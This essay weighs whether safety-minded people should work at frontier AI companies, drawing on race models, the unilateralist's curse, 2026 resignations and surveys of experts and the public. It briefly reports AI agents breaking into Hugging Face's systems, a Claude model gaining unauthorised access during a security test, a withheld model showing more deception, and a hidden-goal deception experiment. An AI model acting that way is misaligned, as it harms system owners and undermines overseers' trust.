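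Even if someone else would build the technology anyway, they might build it later. Amodei called Anthropic's recent six-week delay in training its next model "very substantial" in such a close race. If a six-week delay is substantial, so is bringing the technology forward by six weeks.

A company that makes this argument takes its rivals' behaviour as fixed, while the rivals make the same argument about it. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies called in July 2026 for tools to slow automated AI development. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI laboratory, according to Insider.gr's *Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους*. If these people could act together, there would be far fewer others left to build the technology. One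 obstacle, Benton points out, is that companies could currently face antitrust liability for agreeing to hold back.

The claim that someone else would do the job is most plausible for the lowest-paid jobs. MATS, a research training program, turns away most of its applicants, so a company that loses a junior researcher can find another. But companies have reportedly offered a few researchers hundreds of millions of dollars each, which would make little sense if equally good substitutes were available.

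### Is this builder more careful?

Musk, Altman and Amodei can't all run the most careful company. Each may sincerely believe that he does, but a founder's own opinion is poor evidence of how careful he is.

Anthropic can point to some steps that slow its own development of more capable models. It moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, and is moving more than 100 others, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). It also bars new frontier models from helping to develop more capable ones for 14 days after training. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that no outsider saw the original date for the training run Anthropic says it delayed, or can check when it begins, and that the company kept releasing products in the meantime. But it notes that Anthropic had disclosed a delay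 in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk, and concludes that some delay probably did occur.

According to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*, GPT-6.1 Astra, the model OpenAI held back in September, had shown more deception and done poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both had serious failures. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (Rai, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real system during a security test. Benton thinks Anthropic has avoided anything as bad as the Hugging Face attack partly by luck. Anthropic may well be more careful than OpenAI, but the difference looks small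 compared with the dangers that both companies describe.

The builder should also be compared with whoever would actually take its place. If Anthropic closed, many of its researchers and customers would probably go to OpenAI and Google, and few to the most reckless developer in the world. A careful company may also not stay careful. OpenAI began as the safe alternative to Google, but within six years some of its senior staff had left to found Anthropic with the same aim.

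### Does a place at the frontier bring influence?

Anthropic has long held that leading on safety requires building advanced models, as Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* explained in 2023. The article described an experiment in which Evan Hubinger, who now leads alignment science at the company, was training a version of Claude to secretly aim to use the word "paperclip" as often as possible while appearing to pursue an ordinary goal. The team wanted to know whether standard training with human feedback would remove the deception.

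This kind of work needs a capable model that researchers can retrain. In 2023 that was a good reason to work at a frontier company. Today outsiders can retrain Chinese open-weight models that are only some months behind, so working at a frontier company now gives researchers an advantage only in access to the newest systems and to what the companies keep secret.

Amodei also hopes to influence other companies through what he calls a "race to the top", in which developers compete on safety. There is some evidence for it. Altman agreed to adopt Amodei's proposal for outside evaluators, and OpenAI's leaders published their own plan for limits on superintelligence within hours of Amodei's November essay. But Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei opens by asserting, with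 little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

Zarkesh, a researcher who left Anthropic around the start of September, thinks the race to the top has failed because the company alienated the people it wanted to influence. In an open letter that ITHome's *Anthropic 离职研究员* (2026) summarised, he wrote that Anthropic keeps advancing the frontier largely because it does not trust anyone else to lead. He fears this gives the company a lasting incentive to think badly of its competitors, especially OpenAI.

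Building AI can also make a developer's warnings about it less credible. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of scaring people to win favourable regulation. Albergotti thought the fears were genuine. He also quoted the commentator Liron Shapira, who argued that if people this worried are building AI, "that makes it okay for anybody to build AI".

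### Does another entrant speed up the race?

The claim that entering the race barely speeds it up has the least support. Google merged its two AI groups under pressure from ChatGPT, and SpaceX and Anthropic have since committed huge sums to computing. These companies very likely sped up the race, but nobody can say by how much, because some of this money would have gone to other developers anyway.

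The record on safety practice is mixed. OpenAI wrote a Preparedness Framework for judging whether a model is too risky to release, and Anthropic has tried waiting periods that Amodei now wants Congress to impose on everyone. xAI has less to show, and it faced a backlash over explicit and antisemitic output from its chatbot Grok, as Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* noted.

The claims about influence and speed are in some tension, because a company important enough to change how its competitors treat safety can probably also make them hurry. A safety method can spread through a published paper without adding to that pressure, but a commercial model that wins customers from a rival gives the rival a reason to release its own next model sooner.

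### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to work out how an extra team affects the risk. They wrote it at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, two years before OpenAI was founded.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

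Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. The cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases that the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

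*εse*/*µ* = *ε*/*n*, so *s* = *µ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

The table gives the results of the paper's formulas for *µ* = 2. When *e* = 1, two teams take full precautions, because 2/(1 × 2) = 1. With five teams, each chooses *s* = 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster.

| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
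| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 45% |

Adding teams makes disaster more likely throughout this table, but not in every version of the model. When teams know only their own capability, only weak teams take big risks, and with many teams the winner is unlikely to be weak. In that version, with *µ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk of disaster from 3% to about 1.3%.

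In the model, information makes things worse because a team that can see a close competitor has a reason to hurry. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by enmity, *e*. At full enmity, a lead of 0.5 allows half of full safety, and a lead of 0.1 allows only a tenth. This is worryingly close to the AI industry, where leads last a few months and companies advertise their benchmark scores. Benton wants companies to disclose more about how fast their capabilities are growing, which would be dangerous in the model. But the model's teams cannot use information to make agreements or check that others are keeping them, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can hinder trust.

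The replacement argument depends on some teams being more careful than others, but teams in the model differ only in capability, so it can't show whether a careful entrant does more good than harm. It does show that without enmity (*e* = 0) every team takes full precautions, because none gains by beating a competitor who would be just as safe. The danger comes from wanting to win, whether for money and glory or because a rival would use even a safe AI badly. Amodei's worry about authoritarian powers is enmity in this sense, but the worry of Anthropic's founders that OpenAI was careless is not.

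Other assumptions in the model also matter. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out the assumptions that the first team to finish takes the whole prize and that all teams suffer equally from a disaster. Another is that precautions always slow a team down. According to Nolan, executives at OpenAI and Anthropic dispute this and say that more powerful AI models also tend to follow users' intentions better. If so, the trade-off is weaker than assumed, though Nolan adds that the consequences can be worse when a powerful AI model does go wrong.

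### Newer models

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that if the winner gains a big advantage and everyone shares the catastrophe, players deploy early however large the catastrophe is.

In a simple example, if a company doesn't release first, its rival certainly will. Any release has a 10% chance of causing damage *D* to everyone, and otherwise earns the company that made it $100 billion. A company that releases first expects 0.9 × $100 billion − 0.1 × *D*, while one that lets its rival go first expects 0 − 0.1 × *D*. The expected damage is the same either way, so releasing first is better by $90 billion, even if *D* is the end of the world. This is the replacement argument in its simplest form, and it fails once a company's restraint makes its rival more likely to hold back too.

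*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this step of the argument. It grants that, as supporters of racing see it, the situation resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. But it argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race and that supporters overestimate what the winner would gain, so racing may not be in a country's own interest. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. The disagreement is largely about how rivals respond, which can't be worked out from a formula. Amodei's delay is a small test of how they respond, if competitors can verify that it happened.

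### The resignations of autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on 8 September 2026 that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards AI that can build its own successors. He said Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but believed that no one else would act responsibly, so they had to do it themselves. He called this a "hubristic gamble" that no one should launch "from a private company's Slack", according to Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*.

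Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of faking its concern. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reported that he told Axios he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat competitors, but expected competitive pressure to lead it to do so. He also thought people were using an exaggerated fear of OpenAI and China to justify moving faster. He had been at the company for four months, and none of his equity would vest until six.

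Hubinger replied that Coxon was right about the danger, and personally put the chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He thinks present models pose a low risk but worries about superintelligence. He believes Anthropic is "trying its best", but wrote that it does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who also works on safety at Anthropic, said developers continue because of commercial incentives and a belief that others are less responsible. Marks stays in the hope of making the worst outcomes less likely, according to TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026).

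In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) saw the two men as agreeing about the danger and the race but disagreeing about whether they justify staying.

David Robinson, who led the writing of safety reports for 12 frontier releases at OpenAI, published his reasons for leaving in The Atlantic on 3 October. He objects that OpenAI releases systems, finds problems and then strengthens its safeguards, which he thinks makes periodic failures inevitable. He wants AI companies to run more like nuclear power plants, and thinks stronger incentives for safety will have to come from outside. OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. Robinson had about as much inside influence on safety reporting as anyone could, so his view that change must come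 from outside is worth taking seriously.

Five days later Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who had trained many of the people he was addressing, asked safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) granted that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. But he rejected the claim that America must build advanced AI before China does, and each company's belief that only it would behave morally. He thinks no country or company is ready to build such AI safely. He also said he had ignored warnings for years, "believing what I needed to believe" so that he could keep doing work he loved.

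Bengio has his own interest, which he acknowledged in the article. He runs LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build safer AI and wants to recruit the same people. His alternative is also more attractive than it would have been a few years ago, because Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to the work.

### What one departure changes

A hypothetical example shows how leaving might increase risk. A company is building a system with a 10% chance of causing a disaster. A cautious safety researcher there finds flaws and argues for delays, which keeps the risk 0.2 percentage points lower than it would be without her work. If she leaves and a less cautious successor reduces the risk by only a quarter as much, her departure adds 0.15 percentage points of risk.

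The company also loses talent and falls slightly behind, which raises by one percentage point the chance that a more reckless rival finishes first. If the rival's system has a 15% chance of disaster, that adds another 0.05 points, for a total of 0.2.

On the other side, the company can no longer use her presence to reassure regulators and recruits, and her public resignation makes an industry-wide slowdown a little more likely. If a slowdown would cut the risk from 10% to 5%, her resignation has to raise the chance of a slowdown by 4 percentage points to break even, since 4% of that 5-point reduction is 0.2 points. Very few resignations could do that, though one that tens of millions of people hear about might.

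A researcher who makes models more capable may do little to improve safety, so the 0.15 points no longer apply, and the main effect of leaving is to slow the company down. If the rival is no more reckless, that slowdown does no harm in this example and may give safety researchers more time. Coxon worked on pretraining and Hubinger works on alignment, so Coxon may have been right to leave and Hubinger may be right to stay.

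The calculation also changes if many people act together. OpenAI's staff got Altman reinstated in 2023 by threatening to leave as a group, and an equally united threat over safety would be hard for any company to ignore. But if cautious employees leave one at a time, those who remain will be less worried on average and less likely to make such a threat. At Anthropic, those who remain would also be the ones casting the special votes that employees hold.

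These numbers are guesses, and an employee who wants to stay can easily choose ones that favour staying. Someone with $10 million of unvested stock has a strong reason to overestimate how much the company needs someone arguing for caution. Giving up the stock would not entirely solve the problem, because Bengio mentioned love of the work, not money, when he described his own self-deception.

### Advice to people deciding

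80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, has said that some people might do the most good they can by working at a leading AI company, while others might do great harm. Whether a job involves making models safer or more capable is a reasonable first consideration, though the two can overlap. A method that makes a model follow instructions better also makes it easier to sell, and Bengio thinks companies favour safety work that makes the next model easier to release.

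People can also work on AI outside the frontier companies. Benton left Anthropic for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, because he doubts that political support for slowing down will emerge while the public can't see what happens inside the companies. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes the opposite move. After almost seven years at a philanthropic funder, where he wrote about the risk that AI systems might seek power, Carlsmith joined Anthropic to help design Claude's character. In that role he can shape how a widely used model behaves, but the company decides what else the model will be able to do.

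Anyone who joins to be a cautious voice would do well to write down beforehand what would make them leave, and show it to a friend outside the industry. Zarkesh once called Anthropic's culture a "hive mind", and after leaving he urged his former colleagues to talk to more people elsewhere. Leaving when those conditions are met is easier for someone who doesn't need the next instalment of stock.

### Equity and silence at OpenAI

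Until 2024, people leaving OpenAI also risked losing stock they had already earned if they refused to sign a strict agreement not to criticise the company. A Vox investigation revealed the practice in May of that year, according to Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter*.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned that spring after losing confidence that OpenAI would build AGI responsibly, refused to sign. The New York Times put the equity he was prepared to lose at about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. It would probably be worth several times as much at OpenAI's 2026 valuation.

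Altman said he was "genuinely embarrassed" by the provision and that OpenAI had removed it from its recent exit documents. The company also told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released most of them from their promises not to criticise it, so Kokotajlo appears to have kept his stake. OpenAI said it had never taken vested equity from anyone. But a threat like this can work even if the company never carries it out, because the people who sign keep quiet and the public doesn't learn what they would have said.

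In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter. They asked the companies to stop using such agreements, allow open criticism, set up an anonymous way to report risks, and not retaliate against those who speak out. They wrote that without effective government oversight, employees are "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public". Robinson criticised OpenAI by name in 2026. Under the old terms, that could have put any equity he had already earned at risk. Employees who resign in protest still forfeit their unvested stock.

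## How the people who build AI differ from the people it affects

The people in charge of frontier AI companies would probably differ from the public even if nobody had intended it, because of how they were selected. Before they reached those positions, people chose whether to enter the field, investors chose whom to fund, and some companies failed to compete. Selection continues inside the companies. When worried employees resign, those who remain are less worried on average, even if nobody has changed their mind.

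This selection works through four filters. The belief filter lets in people who expect AI to be important and to turn out well. The motive filter favours people with unusual ambition or a taste for risk or power. The access filter keeps out people without capital, computing power or the right contacts. The survival filter removes companies that slow down and lose money and staff.

Nineteen founders give a rough picture of who gets to build and direct frontier AI. They are Anthropic's seven founders; Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and Musk, who helped found OpenAI; Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman of DeepMind; Page and Brin of Google; Zuckerberg; and Liang and Yan in China. The group is small and someone else might include different people, so the counts below are only illustrative.

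### Belief and motive

Legg and Hassabis set out to build AGI when few companies took the idea seriously. People who thought AGI was impossible would not have joined them, and neither, probably, would people who thought it would be disastrous. Someone who decided in 2015 that nobody should build such systems is unlikely to have spent the next ten years learning to train them.

The filter may select mainly for belief in AI's power, though, which is separate from belief in its goodness. That would help explain why some of the people building AI fastest are also frightened of it. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) surveyed 4,260 AI researchers around the world in the summer of 2024. The roughly half who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely than the others to want AI developed as quickly as possible, but also more likely to name existential risk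 or alignment as their greatest worry (5% against 1%).

There is less evidence about motives. Altman said that doing the job for power "would be closer to true" than other explanations, Brockman asked in his journal how he could reach $1 billion, and Musk exchanged stock he had earned for shares with more votes. But we know about these cases from lawsuits, interviews and securities filings, and few people in other professions have had their motives documented this way.

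The writer Jasmine Sun has interviewed frontier researchers off the record. According to Qureshi, almost none of them knew how to advise an ordinary 17-year-old, and they admitted that mass job losses were coming. A smaller group was indifferent to a future run by AIs, or even preferred it. Few members of the public would share that preference, but off-the-record interviews can't show how common it is inside the companies.

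### Access: a small world with a few backers

Among the 19 founders, contacts seem to matter more than formal qualifications. Seven hold doctorates, three of them in physics, but another seven dropped out of a degree. Eleven worked at OpenAI or helped to found it. Dario Amodei, Brown, Olah and Sutskever had all worked at Google Brain, and Brockman and Daniela Amodei at the payments company Stripe.

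They also shared backers. Peter Thiel, Facebook's first outside investor, pledged money to OpenAI, and his firm, Founders Fund, invested in DeepMind and SpaceX. Musk backed DeepMind before he helped start OpenAI. Jaan Tallinn backed DeepMind and later Anthropic, largely because he worried about AI's dangers. A few early investors could therefore decide which kinds of founder got funding, and some preferred founders who shared their fears about AI.

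Musk, Zuckerberg, Page, Brin and Liang could draw on companies they already controlled. They gained access to the field through success years earlier in online payments, social networking, internet search and finance, and nobody selected them for their judgement about AI.

Daniela Amodei is the only woman among the 19 founders. Women made up 18% of O'Donovan and colleagues' sample, so the founders are more male than the field, which is far more male than the public. With so few founders, the gap between them and the field could be due to chance. If each founder had an independent 18% chance of being a woman, a group of 19 would include at most one woman about 12% of the time.

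About half of the founders come from outside the United States, from countries including Britain, Canada, China, New Zealand, Russia and South Africa. None comes from India or Latin America, and only Musk comes from Africa, though more than two fifths of the world's people live in those places. Most of the founders' companies are in or near San Francisco, London, Hangzhou or Shanghai.

### Survival

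In July 2026, employees of the frontier companies called for tools to slow AI development in "Pacing the Frontier". They described each company as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Experts cited by Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* explained that a company slowing down alone would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals.

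This is mostly a prediction, because no leading company has stopped long enough to test it. Anthropic probably has enough cash to pause for some months. The best evidence for the filter is what happened to people who tried to put limits on a company. DeepMind's founders failed to win independence from Google, and three of the four OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman lost their seats within five days.

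Competition also selects leaders by what they do, whatever they believe. Founders who are frightened of AI can keep their companies if they build as fast as everyone else, and those who fall behind may lose theirs however optimistic they are. Replacing today's leaders with more worried people might therefore change less than the current leaders' critics hope.

### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that when several actors can each take a step without the others' consent, the one who most overrates the step tends to take it. The result can be bad even if all of them are well-meaning and well-informed.

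In their model, *N* actors consider the same project, and each wants to go ahead only if its value to everyone is positive. The true value is *V*, but each actor sees *V* plus a random error. If *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is smaller than *x*, each actor goes ahead with probability 1 − *F*(−*V*), and the probability that at least one does is 1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*.

Suppose the project's true value is −1, so it does more harm than good, and actors' errors in estimating that value are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. An actor goes ahead only if it overestimates the value by more than 1, which happens 16% of the time.

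| Independent actors | Chance that at least one goes ahead |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |

The actors who go ahead believe, on average, that the project is worth about +0.5 (the mean of the normal distribution above the cut-off is −1 + 0.242/0.159). They are sincere, and nobody in the model is greedy or reckless. The ten actors' estimates are unbiased as a group, since their average would usually be close to the true value of −1, but the most optimistic actor decides whether the project goes ahead.

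Having many actors helps when a project is good. If the project's true value is +1, a single actor wrongly holds back 16% of the time, but five independent actors will almost never all hold back. The unilateralist's curse is therefore no reason to think that frontier AI is a bad project, though it does make a founder's decision to go ahead weaker evidence for the project than it seems.

Bostrom and colleagues give an example that resembles the argument for building AI before a rival does. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium might produce an enormous explosion, and decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and told colleagues, which helped start Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

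### How to lift the curse

The simplest remedy is for the actors to share their evidence and reasoning before any of them acts. This works only if they know who the others are and can talk safely. Even then, people who have heard all the same arguments often disagree.

An actor can also discount their own estimate without talking to anyone. Someone who is the only one of five people to think a project is good has probably made the largest error. Careful bidders at an auction reason the same way, since the winner is usually whoever most overvalued the item. In one version of the model, the projects' values follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The best rule for four actors is for each to go ahead only if their own estimate is above 1. For a project worth −1, this cuts the chance that someone goes ahead from 50% to about 9%. It seldom stops a project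 worth +1, since someone still goes ahead 94% of the time.

Most people can't do this calculation, so Bostrom and colleagues also propose that actors keep their own opinion but defer to the group when they act. They could follow existing laws, hold a majority vote, or imagine how a vote would go. If five actors vote on a project worth −1, a majority supports it 3% of the time, compared with the 58% chance that at least one would have gone ahead alone. American microbiologists set a precedent in 1974, when they agreed to stop recombinant DNA research, in which scientists combine genetic material from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar, California, produced guidelines in February 1975.

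Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people cannot carry out a project only because they thought it was a bad idea and never developed the ability. A vote among frontier AI developers would exclude these people, along with everyone else the technology affects. Much of the result would be decided in advance, because people who thought building AI was a bad idea would be less likely to have become developers.

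One objection is that progress often depends on people who ignore the majority. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones, and suggest that a vote including the public might have supported Ellsberg. It isn't clear that such a vote would support the founders of AI companies, given what the public thinks of AI.

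### How well the model fits frontier AI

In the model, each actor errs independently, but AI developers read the same papers, hire one another's staff and watch one another's releases. If half the variance in each actor's error came from a shared source, the chance that at least one of five goes ahead with a project worth −1 would fall from 58% to about 41%. If their errors were identical, it would fall to 16%, the same as for a single actor.

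Agreement is also weaker evidence when it comes from people who tend to make the same mistakes. Five developers who all think frontier AI is worth the risk may be little more reliable than one, especially if they learned to think about AI at the same company.

No developer can act entirely alone, either, because each needs investors, suppliers and the tolerance of a government. In 2026 US export controls led Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and the government made OpenAI delay the full release of one of its models, as Nolan reported. If each builder needed the approval of one particular investor who judged the project's public value independently, the chance that any given builder went ahead would fall from 16% to 2.5%.

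But a builder can ask many investors. With ten to choose from, at least one would approve 82% of the time, and the builder's chance of going ahead would rise back to 13%. Investors also mostly consider whether a project will make them money, not whether it is good for everyone. Suppliers who profit from selling chips are an even weaker check. A government can stop every developer within its borders, but competing governments face the curse too.

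The curse also affects attempts to slow down when any one actor can spoil the plan. Suppose a joint pause has a true value of +1 and needs all five developers to agree, so the decision rests with whichever developer most underrates it. If each wrongly refuses 16% of the time, there is again a 58% chance that at least one refuses.

The model's least accurate assumption here is that a project has the same value whoever carries it out. The founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all thought it mattered a great deal who built powerful AI. They were estimating the value of building it themselves, and that estimate depended heavily on what they thought of their own judgement.

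### Confidence in oneself

Several founders describe the danger of AI in terms as strong as most critics use. Dario Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for human civilisation at 10–25%, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Altman has called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". At least nine of the 19 founders signed a one-sentence public statement in 2023 that called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (2025) lists both Amodeis, Kaplan and Olah as signatories. Altman, Hassabis, Legg, Suleyman and Sutskever also signed.

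The public is gloomier about AI in general than the people who build it, but tends to worry about different things. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observed that until September 2026 much of the backlash had been about lost jobs, faked videos, power bills and data centres. It also reported that critics see hypocrisy or marketing when people warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up development. Altman and Musk were warning about AI before OpenAI existed, when they had no product to sell, though some of the founders' warnings may well be marketing.

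If the warnings are sincere, these founders can't all be optimistic about the risk. They might expect enormous benefits, and accept a 10% chance of disaster for a 90% chance of curing most diseases. They might believe the danger will come whatever they do, as Musk has indicated. Or they might think the danger is smaller when they are in charge, which requires a high opinion of themselves but no optimism about AI.

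Research on other industries makes that plausible. Arnold Cooper, Carolyn Woo and William Dunkelberg surveyed almost 3,000 American entrepreneurs for *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (1988). They found that 81% put their own chance of success at 70% or more, and a third thought success was certain. The entrepreneurs were much less confident about other businesses like theirs.

Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo tested the idea experimentally in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999). Volunteers decided whether to enter a market in which only the highest-ranked entrants made money. More people entered when the ranking depended on their skill at puzzles or trivia than when it depended on chance. The difference was largest among people who had volunteered knowing that skill would count. They seem to have overlooked that their competitors had volunteered for the same reason.

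Musk, Altman and Amodei each compete with others who also think they can be trusted with the technology. Selection for self-confidence explains these founders better than selection for optimism, because it accounts for why they both warn about AI and build it. This is still a guess about their psychology. A better test would be to ask each founder how likely disaster is if their own company leads, and how likely it is if each rival does. If every founder gave their own company the lowest figure, at most one of them could be right about whose lead is safest.

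### What experts and the public think

Surveys show that AI experts and the public differ widely over AI's benefits and much less over its harms. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compared 5,410 randomly sampled American adults with 1,013 US-based experts who had been authors or presenters at 21 AI conferences. O'Donovan and colleagues compared the researchers they surveyed with respondents to a 2023 official survey of the British public. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) surveyed 76 academics and industry professionals and 212 members of the public, mostly Europeans recruited through mailing lists and social media.

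The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the newest figures, which come from a panel that regularly forecasts AI's progress.

| Survey and date of the answers | View | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and colleagues, 2024 | AI will be good for the US over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | AI will be good for the US over the next 20 years | 57.5% | 42.0% |
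| McClain and colleagues, 2024 | AI will benefit me personally | 76% | 24% |
| McClain and colleagues, 2024 | AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 (public: 2023) | AI's risks outweigh its benefits | 9% | 28% |
| Loakman and Lin, 2025 | AI's present effect on society is negative | 46% | 83% |

The experts' answers to the question about the United States barely differ between 2024 and 2026, but the public's differ by 25 percentage points. Public opinion may have changed, but people who keep answering questionnaires about AI forecasts are also probably more interested in AI than most. McClain and colleagues' random sample represents the public as a whole better. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), a later survey of 5,023 American adults, shows no sign that the public had become more positive about AI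 by June 2025. About half expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively and forming meaningful relationships.

Most of the experts in McClain and colleagues' survey were men, but this explains little of the gap between the experts and the public. Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to be good for the country. With equal numbers of men and women, the experts' overall figure would have been about 50% instead of 56%, still nearly three times the public's 17%.

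Self-interest may explain more of the experts' optimism, since 76% of them expected to benefit personally, but protecting their careers is unlikely to be their only reason. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, most of whom don't work in AI. Of these, 69.8% expected AI to be good for the United States, a higher share than among the experts.

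The groups are much closer in their views on harms. The researchers surveyed by O'Donovan and colleagues had the same top three concerns as the British public: disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime. McClain and colleagues found that 70% of experts and 66% of the public were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI. Experts and the public differed more over job losses, with 25% of experts and 56% of the public highly concerned. An AI researcher who loses a job can probably find another more easily than a cashier can.

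O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, in which 41% of the scientists saw both large risks and large benefits in AI, compared with 21% of the public. The founders who warn about AI while building it are an extreme case of this attitude, which is fairly common among scientists.

### How dangerous, and how fast

Of the researchers whom O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed, 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. The results are compatible, because someone can take a 10% chance of extinction seriously and still worry more about misinformation this year. O'Donovan and colleagues object that the earlier survey, run by a group focused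 on existential risk, encouraged respondents to forecast things they couldn't know.

There is less evidence about how fast people want AI to develop. Roughly a third of Grace and colleagues' respondents wanted slower progress, and slightly more wanted faster progress. In a July 2023 YouGov poll of American voters for the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours stricter controls, 72% wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up. The questions were worded differently and both surveys are old, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

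The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" wanted the means to slow down later but did not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". The signatories' views may still be closer to the public's than their employers' conduct suggests.

### How far experts stand in for frontier staff

None of these surveys sampled the staff of frontier companies as a separate group. About 77% of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and only about 5% of the people invited completed the survey. McClain and colleagues' experts came from conferences that also covered business, policy and ethics. Loakman and Lin started with only 33 industry professionals, before excluding people whose self-rated knowledge of AI was too low.

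Comparisons between industry and university researchers within the samples suggest how frontier staff might differ from the samples as a whole. In McClain and colleagues' survey, 60% of university experts had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts at companies. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms were more likely to think the public worries too much about AI's risks. However, Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* found that industry and university researchers gave similar answers on existential risk.

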